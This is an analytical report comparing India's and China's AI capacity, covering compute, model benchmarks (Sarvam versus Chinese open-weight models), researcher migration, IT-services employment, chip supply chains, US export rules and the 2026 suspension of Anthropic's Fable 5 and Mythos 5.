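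Chinese companies therefore can't count on American chips, even when they are allowed to buy them. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series, produced by SMIC, China's largest foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs). SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits, so it has to expose each layer several times with older machines. This is slower and spoils more chips.

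Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2025 it began selling a system that links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack has 72 GPUs. This makes the electricity bill much higher, but China can afford that more easily than most countries. Huawei's share of the world's AI computing power is still small, though Stanford HAI finds it is growing.

The controls seem to have limited the scale of China's AI training more than the quality of its models. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and training Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10^26, about 33 times as much. Epoch marks both estimates as speculative, but the gap is so large that even sizeable errors would not close it. Yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher on Epoch's index. The shortage of computing has also pushed Chinese engineers to use it more efficiently. Moonshot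 reports that changes to K3's architecture and training made its use of computing 250% more efficient.

### The gap in numbers

The indicators below measure the development gap, and most of the figures come from Stanford HAI. The test score comes from *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which later ranked Kimi K3 third. The research spending and electricity figures are rounded official statistics.

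| Indicator | China | India | Source | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4bn | $4.1bn | Stanford HAI | State funds, and what large companies spend on themselves |
| Private AI investment, 2013–25 | $131.8bn | $15.4bn | Stanford HAI | The same |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 161 | 108 | Stanford HAI | The size of the companies |
| Public money for AI | $184bn (2000–2023) | $1.25bn (budget for five years from 2024) | Stanford HAI; Indian cabinet | Different periods; India's figure is a ceiling |
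| R&D as a share of GDP | About 2.7% (2024) | About 0.64% (2020–21) | National statistics | How much of it concerns AI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | Not among the seven places charted | Stanford HAI | Models that the compilers did not find notable |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 10,000 TWh | About 2,000 TWh | National statistics | Whether data centres can get it |
| Data centres, 2025 | 449 | 153 | Stanford HAI | Their size, and how many run AI |
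| Installed AI compute | No comparable count | 38,231 GPUs in the public pool (March 2026) | Indian government | Private and foreign-owned chips in India |
| Score of a model with about 100bn parameters, April 2026 | 23 (GLM-4.5-Air) | 18 (Sarvam 105B) | Artificial Analysis | China's much larger models |

The first row makes India look closer to China than it is. Its three-to-one ratio in private investment leaves out Chinese state funding and what companies like Alibaba spend on their own data centres. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than four times the table's figure for private Chinese investment in 2025, which excludes Alibaba's spending because no outside investor was buying a stake. DeepSeek's new funding round alone could match that 2025 figure.

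India compares better with China on the number of newly funded AI companies, with two-thirds as many. Indian founders can therefore raise initial funding, but they are much less likely to raise very large sums. This matters less for a company that sells AI software to banks than for one that trains models.

China spends roughly 20 times as much on research as India, because it spends a larger share of its GDP and its economy is nearly five times the size. Little of that money is for AI, but it pays for the laboratories, doctorates and chip factories that an AI industry relies on. India's figure is several years old, but its research spending has stayed below 1% of GDP for decades.

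The count of data centres is the least useful row in the table, because a small server room for a regional bank and a campus with 100,000 GPUs each count as one. Germany has 529 data centres, more than China, but China is generally thought to have more computing power. Electricity generation is a better guide to what a country could build. China generates about five times as much electricity as India, with a similar population.

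The number of AI chips in each country is the most important indicator and the hardest to find data for. The world had AI chips equivalent to about 17.1 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Stanford's figures, which come from Epoch, break down this total by chip designer rather than by country. India's public pool is about 0.2% of the total, even if every chip in it is as fast as an H100. If China had a twentieth of the total, which is probably too low, it would have around 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 22 times India's pool. Private companies in India own more chips than the pool contains, so the true ratio is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be below ten.

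### Sarvam against the Chinese models

Sarvam 105B, released by Sarvam AI in February 2026, is the best test of what India can build alone. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* compares it with several Chinese open-weight models. GLM-4.5-Air, from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai, is almost exactly the same size. DeepSeek R1 is much larger, and the version compared dates from May 2025.

| Test | What it measures | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek R1 |
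|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 81.7 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short programming problems | 71.7 | 59.5 | 73.3 |
| Tau2 | Using tools to complete a customer's task | 68.3 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

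On these figures, Sarvam 105B beats the Chinese model of its own size on everything except repairing software, and roughly matches a much larger Chinese model, then nine months old. That would be a very good result for a company training at this scale for the first time.

Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and reversed the ranking, scoring GLM-4.5-Air at 23 and Sarvam 105B at 18. The results probably differ because the tests were different. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of a hard set of command-line programming tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. Sarvam 105B also did badly on a factual knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, because it tends to guess instead of declining to answer. Several of the benchmarks in Sarvam's table are older and widely known, and developers have learned to do well on them.

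The two sets of results partly agree. Both show Sarvam 105B ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at using tools to complete tasks (25 to 21 on the Artificial Analysis agentic index) and behind it at serious software work. Sarvam 105B also uses fewer active parameters, so it is cheaper to run. But the smaller Sarvam 30B scored 12 overall, while Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash, a model of about the same size, scored 30. GLM-4.7-Flash also comfortably beat Sarvam 105B, with less than a third of its parameters.

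None of these is China's best model, Kimi K3, which its developer, Moonshot, compares with the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By the time K3 appeared, India's Sarvam was competing against smaller models. In November 2026 it released an update, Sarvam-105B-1711, which it places among lightweight, low-cost "Flash-Lite" models, according to Kanchwala in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. The update averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The best Indian model is thus about level with the small models of the leading American companies, while the best Chinese model is close to their large ones.

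#### Indian languages

India may well be ahead in its own languages. Sarvam AI wrote 110 English questions on general topics, science, mathematics and programming, and translated them into 22 Indian languages, both in each language's own script and in the Latin letters that many Indians use when texting. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers, one from Sarvam's model and one from another, for fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% in the three technical subjects.

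The test has weaknesses, though a margin that wide is hard to dismiss. Sarvam designed it. The 4,840 prompts are versions of only 110 questions, and questions translated from English may differ from what a farmer in Odisha would ask. The judge was another AI model, which may not understand Santali or Manipuri well. The win rate measures which answer the judge preferred, not how often either was right. The test also predates Kimi K3, so Sarvam's lead over the best Chinese model of late 2026 could be smaller or gone. A blind comparison by native speakers, using questions they wrote themselves, would address most of these weaknesses.

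Sarvam's cost advantage is more secure. Its tokeniser, like Chariot's, uses fewer tokens for Indian-language text than other open models' tokenisers do, so each answer takes less computing.

#### How much of this is about chips

Sarvam AI trained its 105B model on 12 trillion tokens with about 10 billion active parameters, which by the usual rule takes about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times as much, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. This difference in training compute surely explains some of the gap in quality.

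Sarvam's allocation of chips could in theory have covered DeepSeek-V3's training run seven times over. DeepSeek had years of practice, and Sarvam was probably shorter of experience, data and time than of chips. This is good for India, since a second attempt should go better than the first. In July 2026, Sarvam announced that it would train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). A shortage of chips could limit a run of that size.

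### Foreign data centres in India

The public pool is arguably a poor measure of India's computing power, because far more is planned. In December 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon promised to invest over $35 billion by 2030. India has also joined OpenAI's partnership programme for national data centres, and Nvidia is working with Indian telecoms companies to build what it calls AI factories.

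Microsoft's and Amazon's pledges total $52.5 billion, which is 42 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget and almost exactly what Alibaba promised to spend in three years. Amazon's share also covers logistics, and companies often announce more than they build. But if Microsoft spent a third of its pledge on chips and the buildings to house them, at roughly $50,000 per H100-equivalent, India would gain more than 110,000 H100-equivalents, about three times the public pool.

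Those chips would narrow the gap in computing capacity on Indian soil. Indian companies would get faster responses and could keep their data in the country. The Indian government would have legal authority over the buildings and could tax and inspect them. But Microsoft would decide who uses the chips and on what terms, and it must obey American law, including any future limits on what foreign customers may train. It could also use the servers for customers in Europe or the Gulf. China's position is different because Alibaba answers to Beijing, and an increasing share of Alibaba's chips could come from Huawei.

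Indian ownership solves part of the problem. Sarvam sells Indian companies access to models hosted in India through a service called Token Factory, which runs on GPUs it obtained without public subsidy. No foreign cloud company can switch the service off, although the chips still come from abroad. Controlling the computing does not guarantee control of the models, however. Many of Token Factory's customers use other developers' open-weight models, and critics in India have complained that a company founded to build Indian AI is renting out foreign AI instead.

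### What open weights change

Those critics raise the more serious objection to any measurement of the gap. If India can download the best Chinese models for free, its inability to build equally good ones may matter little.

Chinese companies publish their models' weights partly because it is good business. They can still charge for running the models in the cloud, for adapting them and for agents built on them, as People's Daily points out. Export controls probably give them another reason, because a company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can let those customers run the models on their own chips. The models are popular, and Xinhua reports that they accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. However, state media have an incentive to choose flattering numbers, and downloads don't measure regular use.

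Users of open models are also close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index.

India would need much less hardware to run Kimi K3 than to train such a model. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 18 H100s, or about 30 to leave room for the text it is processing. A thousand of the IndiaAI Mission's idle chips could run about 30 copies, each serving many people at once. For smaller jobs, a compressed version of Sarvam's 105B model fits on a single chip.

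Other governments have already built on Chinese models. AI Singapore, a national programme, based its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, which had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, three times as much text as Sarvam had for its own largest model. If the only aim were to give Indian officials a capable assistant in Tamil or Assamese next year, adapting a strong Chinese model would probably work better than training one from scratch. Whether an Indian ministry, let alone the army, should trust such a model is a separate security question.

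Published weights come without most of what a developer needs to build the next model. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models worldwide for 2025, 80 of which came without their training code. Developers usually also keep private their training data and what their engineers learned from failed experiments. An Indian team can adjust Kimi K3 and study how it behaves, but would still have to work out on its own how to build a better model.

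The supply of open Chinese models could also stop. Each company decides model by model whether to publish. Alibaba only sold access to Qwen3-Max in 2025, but planned to publish the larger Qwen3.8 in 2026. Beijing could make that decision for all of them, perhaps during a border crisis. India would keep the models it had already downloaded but lose access to new ones. For newer models, it would then depend on American companies or on what its own engineers could build.

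## Where Indian and Chinese AI researchers train and work

India trains many engineers who can work with AI but far fewer scientists who can advance it, and most of those scientists build their careers abroad. AI skills are more prominent in Indian LinkedIn profiles than in those of any other country ranked. But at NeurIPS 2025, one of the most selective AI conferences, India's institutions together had fewer authors than Tsinghua University in Beijing. China also used to lose most of its best researchers, but nearly 70% now stay.

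### What the rankings count

Stanford HAI's AI Index publishes a LinkedIn measure that compares how prominently AI skills feature in a country's profiles with the world average. Members write their own profiles, and an AI skill can range from building a system to writing prompts. In India, as in the United States, skills in using AI tools have recently spread faster than skills in building them. China isn't in the ranking, so the ranking doesn't show that India is ahead of it. LinkedIn closed its last Chinese service in 2023.

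GitHub, a site where programmers share code, at least shows what people have made. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) cites a forecast that India will have more developers there than the United States by 2028. Most AI projects on the site attract little interest, so Stanford HAI also counts those with at least ten stars, which work like bookmarks from other users. India has about half as many of these as China. The real gap is probably larger, because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites instead.

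Stanford HAI also uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks people who publish AI research, file patents or release models. India has the second-highest number of these people in the data, which leaves out China. Of the Indians, 18.5% hold a doctorate, compared with 42% of the Americans. India falls to fifth when only people with doctorates are counted, behind the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada.

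According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India produces more bachelor's graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, and China exceeds the United States in both bachelor's graduates and PhDs. CSET's *Mapping India's AI Potential*, an older study from Georgetown University, found that India had almost twice as many master's graduates in engineering as the United States but less than a third as many PhDs.

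India does worst on papers at leading conferences, where reviewers reject most submissions. It ranked 14th for 2018 to 2023 in a study by the Indian AI accelerator Change Engine, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research*. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the eight countries with the most authors, and India isn't one of them. Australia is eighth with 455, so India has at most 455, and China has at least 26 times as many as India.

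| Measure | India | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skills in LinkedIn profiles (world average = 1) | 3.0 | Not ranked | 2.0 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of GitHub AI projects with 10 or more stars, 2025 | 5.2% | 11.0% | 31.7% | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 50,460 | Not covered | 220,520 | Stanford HAI |
| Those with doctorates | About 9,300 | Not covered | About 92,600 | Calculated from the same data |
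| Share of papers at ten leading conferences, 2018–23 | 1.4% | 22.8% | 30.4% | Outlook Business |
| Authors at NeurIPS 2025 | At most 455 | 12,046 | 9,058 | Paper Copilot |

### How many stay at home

The best evidence on migration comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago. The tracker samples researchers who published at the NeurIPS conference, whom it treats as roughly the top fifth of the field. It uses the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a proxy for origin, then records where that person went to graduate school and where they work. The first edition covered 675 authors from 2019, and the second covered the 2022 conference.

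In the 2019 sample, 37% of researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees were at Chinese institutions and 56% were at American ones, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). By 2025, nearly 70% were in China, according to The Economist's analysis of that year's conference, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. (City AM calls this more than double the 2019 share, but it is slightly less than double 37%.) Over the same period, researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees grew from 29% of the total to about half. Together, these figures mean that people who trained in China and stayed there went from about 11% of the world's leading AI researchers to about 35%.

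MacroPolo found that nearly all the researchers with Indian undergraduate degrees worked abroad in 2019, while a fifth worked in India in 2022. This is progress if it holds, but the 2019 sample had only about 44 Indian graduates at American institutions. The share of the world's top researchers who came from India also fell between the two editions.

IndiaAI, summarising the 2019 edition, reports that 12% of the world's top AI researchers had Indian first degrees, second only to the Americans with 35%. None of the Indian-educated researchers worked in India. These percentages must describe a smaller elite within the sample, because Americans made up 20% of the full sample and Chinese 29%.

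The most quoted figure on India's brain drain is a net outflow of 16.9 in 2025, the largest in the Zeki data. ThePrint gives no unit, so the figure looks like a percentage, but it is a number of people averaged over twelve months. If the underlying counts are monthly, as the chart's label suggests, India lost about 200 more AI authors and inventors than it gained that year, or 0.4% of its total.

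### Why Indian researchers leave

More than 70% of the Indian graduates in MacroPolo's 2019 data went to the United States for graduate school. CSET says so many Indian doctoral students go abroad because Indian universities are weak. The vast majority of foreigners who finish a PhD in the United States stay there. By then they have an American supervisor and colleagues, and usually an American job offer.

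Higher pay also draws Indian researchers to the United States. In 2023 the Indian government raised its standard doctoral fellowship to ₹37,000 a month, or about $5,400 a year. American computer science departments commonly pay doctoral students $35,000 or more. Lower living costs in India offset some of this difference, but they do much less to offset the salaries American AI companies pay after the doctorate.

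Access to chips is probably less of an obstacle than it was, at least for modest experiments, because the IndiaAI Mission has idle GPUs that students can apply to use. A doctoral student in India is more likely to lack a supervisor who has trained a large model, or a nearby company that wants to hire someone to train one.

Chinese AI researchers have much less need to go abroad for frontier work than they did ten years ago, when few employers at home offered it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others now do, and working there doesn't require a second language. Chinese companies also recruit overseas. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes recruiters at NeurIPS 2025 speaking both English and Chinese, and a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the conference's top papers. In India, few domestic employers besides Sarvam train large models. Google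 and Microsoft run good research laboratories in Bengaluru, but the US parent companies decide what to do with the results.

Suri points out that top researchers gather where other researchers, funders and companies already are, which makes it hard for a country that starts behind to catch up. He proposes training researchers at 25 to 30 universities and concentrating money on four to six research centres that pay internationally competitive salaries. The Indian government is supporting 500 PhD scholars through the IndiaAI Mission, according to PIB, while Tsinghua alone had 859 authors at a single conference.

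Both governments have also tried to bring researchers home. From 2008, China's Thousand Talents Plan offered scientists abroad high salaries, housing and laboratory budgets to return. India's VAJRA scheme, which began in 2017, pays overseas scientists to visit for one to three months a year, which is long enough to work on joint papers but too short to run a laboratory. Ray (2026), in *India's AI playbook*, notes newer measures to keep and attract talent, though India remains a major exporter of it.

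Returning researchers, however, account for little of China's rise. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who were working in the United States at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. China gained mostly because its younger graduates never left. This is an argument for India to fund doctoral places and laboratories before schemes to bring back professors from California.

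### American visas in 2025 and 2026

Tighter American visa rules may help India keep more of its AI researchers. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, for an initial twelve months. Indians receive about 70% of these visas. Officials clarified that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were switching from a student visa. From February 2026, a new rule also favored better-paid applicants in the annual H-1B lottery.

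Both changes most hurt engineers whom companies recruit directly from India on ordinary salaries. An Indian with a new Stanford doctorate and an offer from a leading AI company avoids the fee and has better odds in the lottery than before. Student visas matter more for research because they affect where people start their doctorates. American consulates stopped booking new student visa interviews for several weeks in mid-2025, when many students were preparing to travel.

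The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from all countries has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year, according to ThePrint's summary of the AI Index. Arrivals were therefore already about 45% below their 2017 level before the last year's fall, so the new visa rules can't be the whole cause. The latest drop may also be overstated, since researchers who move take time to publish from a new address.

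ThePrint concludes that Indian talent is beginning to stay home. This is plausible, and MacroPolo's 2022 figure supports it, but India still had the largest net outflow in the Zeki data in 2025. A student who can't get to California may also choose Toronto, London or Singapore over Chennai.

### Founders who came back

Even a few returnees can matter if they start companies. Yang Zhilin earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. Of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang found, two had started companies and five had become professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can train more researchers.

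Chariot is the closest Indian equivalent. Faisal names its founders as Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan, both Stanford alumni. The company describes them as former researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta's FAIR laboratory in an announcement published by Odisha Diary as *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026). Bhooshan had earlier founded Gan AI, which helps explain why Chariot took Gan's place in the IndiaAI Mission. He was therefore already building AI in India before the American visa changes, so Chariot is poor evidence that those changes are driving founders home.

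In Chariot's own tests, its real-time speech recognition was more accurate than every rival's in the ten most spoken Indian languages, even though some rival systems processed the whole recording before transcribing it. Speech recognition is a good problem for a small team because it needs far less computing than a general model and the customers are local.

Others may follow. Business Today's *Former OpenAI executive returns to India* (2026) reports that Anadkat, who spent nearly four years at OpenAI, returned in June to start an AI company but had not revealed what it would do. He said he had met a growing number of people in the region who no longer saw Silicon Valley as the only place for an ambitious company. Yang raised more than a billion dollars and hired from a large pool of Chinese graduates. An Indian founder with the same training would struggle to find comparable funding or graduates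 at home.

### What AI is doing to IT services

Most Indians with AI skills don't work in research. Many work for IT services firms such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, which write and maintain software for foreign clients. Others work in global capability centres, offices in India that foreign companies run for their own operations. The centres employ 2.36 million people, according to *The Country That Trains the World's AI Engineers* (Kankar, 2026). AI can do a growing share of the work at both kinds of employer.

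So far, the effect on jobs looks more like a hiring freeze than a collapse. Lan (2026), in *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, cites the industry association Nasscom for a net loss of 1,427 jobs in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.03% of the industry's more than five million workers. Yet software services exports grew 8.2% to $221.4 billion over the year to March 2026. If an industry can grow that fast without adding staff, new graduates will be the first to have trouble finding work. Lan's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to flatter India, but the figures come from Indian institutions.

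Few people who lose their jobs to AI will become researchers. An engineer who maintains a bank's payment system might learn to adapt an open-weight model in a few months, while a doctorate takes about five years and requires a university place. Retraining would therefore help India use AI, including in its armed forces, more than it would help India build advanced models.

Over time, the squeeze could reduce the number of people who study engineering. The prospect of an IT job is a major reason Indian families pay for engineering degrees, and in a survey that Lan cites, 56% of Indian technology workers said they would prefer their children not to enter the industry. Fewer safe jobs could also push some strong graduates towards doctorates, since they would give up less by staying at university. But this would help only if India had enough doctoral places and fellowships for them. Lan also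 complains that the industry passes much of its growth on to shareholders instead of investing it in adapting to AI. India's engineering base seems more likely to shrink than to become a research workforce.

### What better teams could do with the same chips

If India's best researchers came home and formed a team as skilled as DeepSeek's, they could train a model similar to DeepSeek-V3 with the chips and money India already has. Sarvam's compute allocation could have covered V3's training run several times over, leaving plenty for experiments. Training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max would have been harder, because a single run would have used more than half the allocation.

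India would then be perhaps one to two years behind China's best models, instead of competing with the small ones. That large improvement wouldn't take many people. DeepSeek built V3 with a team of roughly 200, which is about India's possible net loss of researchers each year.

Employing such a team of 200 people at $300,000 each, well below what the top American laboratories pay, would cost $60 million a year, a fifth of Sarvam's latest funding round. The team would also need far more chips to train a successor to Kimi K3 or to serve hundreds of millions of users. India could probably support one team of this quality on its present budget, while China already has several.

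## India's dependence on foreign chips, components and models

Even an Indian team as good as DeepSeek's would have to work on imported chips. American companies design nearly all the AI chips used in India, and a Taiwanese company makes most of them. American companies also sell the most capable models. China supplies much of the electronics around the chips, most of the magnets in Indian electric motors, and the open-weight models that a growing number of Indian companies run. India's two main suppliers are therefore China, whose army it faces in the Himalaya, and the United States, which has no treaty obligation to keep supplying it.

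| Link | Who supplies India | Who could cut it off | How soon it would hurt | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google | Washington, or the companies | A year or more | An Indian GPU, promised by 2029 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | Washington; China, by blockading Taiwan | A year or more | None in India |
| Servers | American and Taiwanese makers, some with Indian plants | Washington; Beijing for some parts | Months | Indian assemblers, using imported chips |
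| Cloud | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Washington, or the companies | The same day | Yotta, Tata, Jio and other Indian firms |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Washington, or the companies | The same day | Open-weight models, Sarvam |
| Rare-earth magnets | China | Beijing | About two months | Japanese magnets; Indian plants later |
| Electronic components | Mostly China | Beijing | Weeks to months | Dearer imports; new Indian plants |

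By these rough timings, a three-week border face-off would end before a chip embargo did much harm, but losing a cloud service would do harm on the first day. The standoff in Ladakh lasted more than four years, long enough for every item in the table to matter.

### Chips from America and Taiwan

All the GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission's public pool come from American companies, according to Analytics India Magazine, and most are Nvidia's, according to Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026). Rising Kashmir's *The Sovereignty Mirage* cites an estimate by Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, that India as a whole imports 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year for about $2 billion. That is $80,000 to $100,000 per GPU, well above the usual price of an H100, so the total probably includes servers and networking.

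Being able to pay for foreign chips isn't always enough to get them. Gupta told ThePrint that Nvidia assessed Yotta's power supply, data centre and skills before it would sell to the company.

If sales stopped tomorrow, the chips already in India would keep running, most of them for several years. Existing projects might be barely affected at first, because so much of the public pool is idle. The cutoff would hurt plans that need new hardware, such as Sarvam's trillion-parameter model.

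The government has promised an Indian GPU by 2029. An opinion article in Rising Kashmir objects that the state has made no commitment to buy the chip and is meanwhile paying developers to get used to Nvidia, whose CUDA software most AI programmers rely on. The objection is fair but overstates the reliance on Nvidia a little, since much AI code now also runs on AMD's and Google's chips.

Manufacturing is a bigger problem, because TSMC or another foreign chipmaker such as Samsung would still have to make any competitive Indian GPU. Their factories use American equipment, which lets Washington restrict what they make even for customers outside the United States. Chip-design software is also largely American, and the United States stopped its sale to China for several weeks in 2025.

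India is stronger in other data-centre equipment. Companies such as Netweb assemble AI servers in India, but with imported chips. According to Bhandari's *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), Indian firms are also among the world's top ten suppliers of backup power units and switchgear for large data centres.

Cloud services are easier to replace than chips, but they fail much faster when a supplier cuts them off. In July 2025, according to Business Today (2026), Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union had just sanctioned Nayara, but neither India nor the United States had. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

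### What India's own chip plants will make

India's semiconductor programme, Semicon India, began in December 2021 with ₹76,000 crore, over seven times the budget of the country's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. By August 2025 the government had approved ten projects under it.

The most important project is a factory that Tata Electronics is building at Dholera in Gujarat with the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. It will make chips at process sizes from 28 to 110 nanometres, with a planned output of 50,000 wafers a month. The government's original target for the first chips was December 2026, with volume production to follow.

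Most of the other approved plants package and test chips made elsewhere. Micron's plant at Sanand, also in Gujarat, packages and tests memory chips. HCL and Foxconn plan to package chips that control screens. A factory in Odisha is to make silicon carbide devices for power electronics.

None of these plants can make an AI chip like the H100. A process size is now mostly a label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre process, which fits 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre graphics chip, from 2015, had 8 billion on 601 square millimetres. At that older density, the H100's transistors would cover about 6,000 square millimetres, seven times the area of the largest chip a standard lithography machine can print. A designer could spread them over several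 chips, but those chips would use far more electricity and lose time moving data between them.

AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a difficult kind of packaging that joins the memory to the processor. India does not make this memory or do this packaging at scale.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, has spoken of India making 7-nanometre chips by 2030 and 3-nanometre chips by 2032. This is very ambitious for a country whose first 28-nanometre factory is only now due to start. Unlike China, though, India could buy the most advanced lithography machines.

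28-nanometre chips are good enough for many radios, sensors, vehicles and drone controllers. India's semiconductor programme is therefore likely to help its army put equipment into service years before it helps anyone in India train a large model.

### American export rules and Pax Silica

US policy on chip exports to India has changed quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen places, mostly close allies, could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. India was in the middle tier, where buyers would need licences.

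The rule exempted small orders and offered special status to trusted data-centre operators. It capped other purchases at about 50,000 H100-equivalents per middle-tier country until the end of 2027. If the IndiaAI Mission's 38,231 chips had all been H100s bought under that cap, they would have used up about three-quarters of it.

The cap never took effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. India remained under the controls of 2022 and 2023, which require licences for sales to China, the other embargoed countries and a further group that includes the Gulf states. Ordinary sales to India do not need a licence, but sales to an Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company would.

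Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, seemed to make India's position safer. India was not among the first signatories in December 2025, but it signed on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit in Delhi. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the signing as a sign that US-India relations were recovering after a turbulent year. The two governments also signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* describes as a bilateral addendum. Ahmad's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) reports that China opposed India's joining.

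The declaration promises trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. As of March, Bhandari found few details and no licensing requirement attached to it. He advised the State Department to assure countries that it would not arbitrarily withdraw American technology once they had adopted it. Three months later the US government did roughly that.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

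On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a closely related model, for selected customers. Three days later, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

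A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against helping hackers. The company replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find.

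The US order suspending foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates its withdrawal to 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that neither model needed an export licence any longer. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, among other things.

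The shutdown probably did little practical harm in India, since users could switch to Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, but it was a political shock. India is Anthropic's second-largest market (Stan, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, 2026). Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, said there was "simply no alternative" to sovereign AI, meaning AI that India could build and run without another state's permission (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). The government began to plan AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

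Others called for India to embrace open models, including Chinese ones, or to set up a fund of ₹500 billion a year. The fund's annual budget would be nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget, which India has struggled to spend.

India also asked the United States to assure it of reliable access to AI technology. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics ministry, made the request at a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that American officials had said access "once it is provided, will not be cut off".

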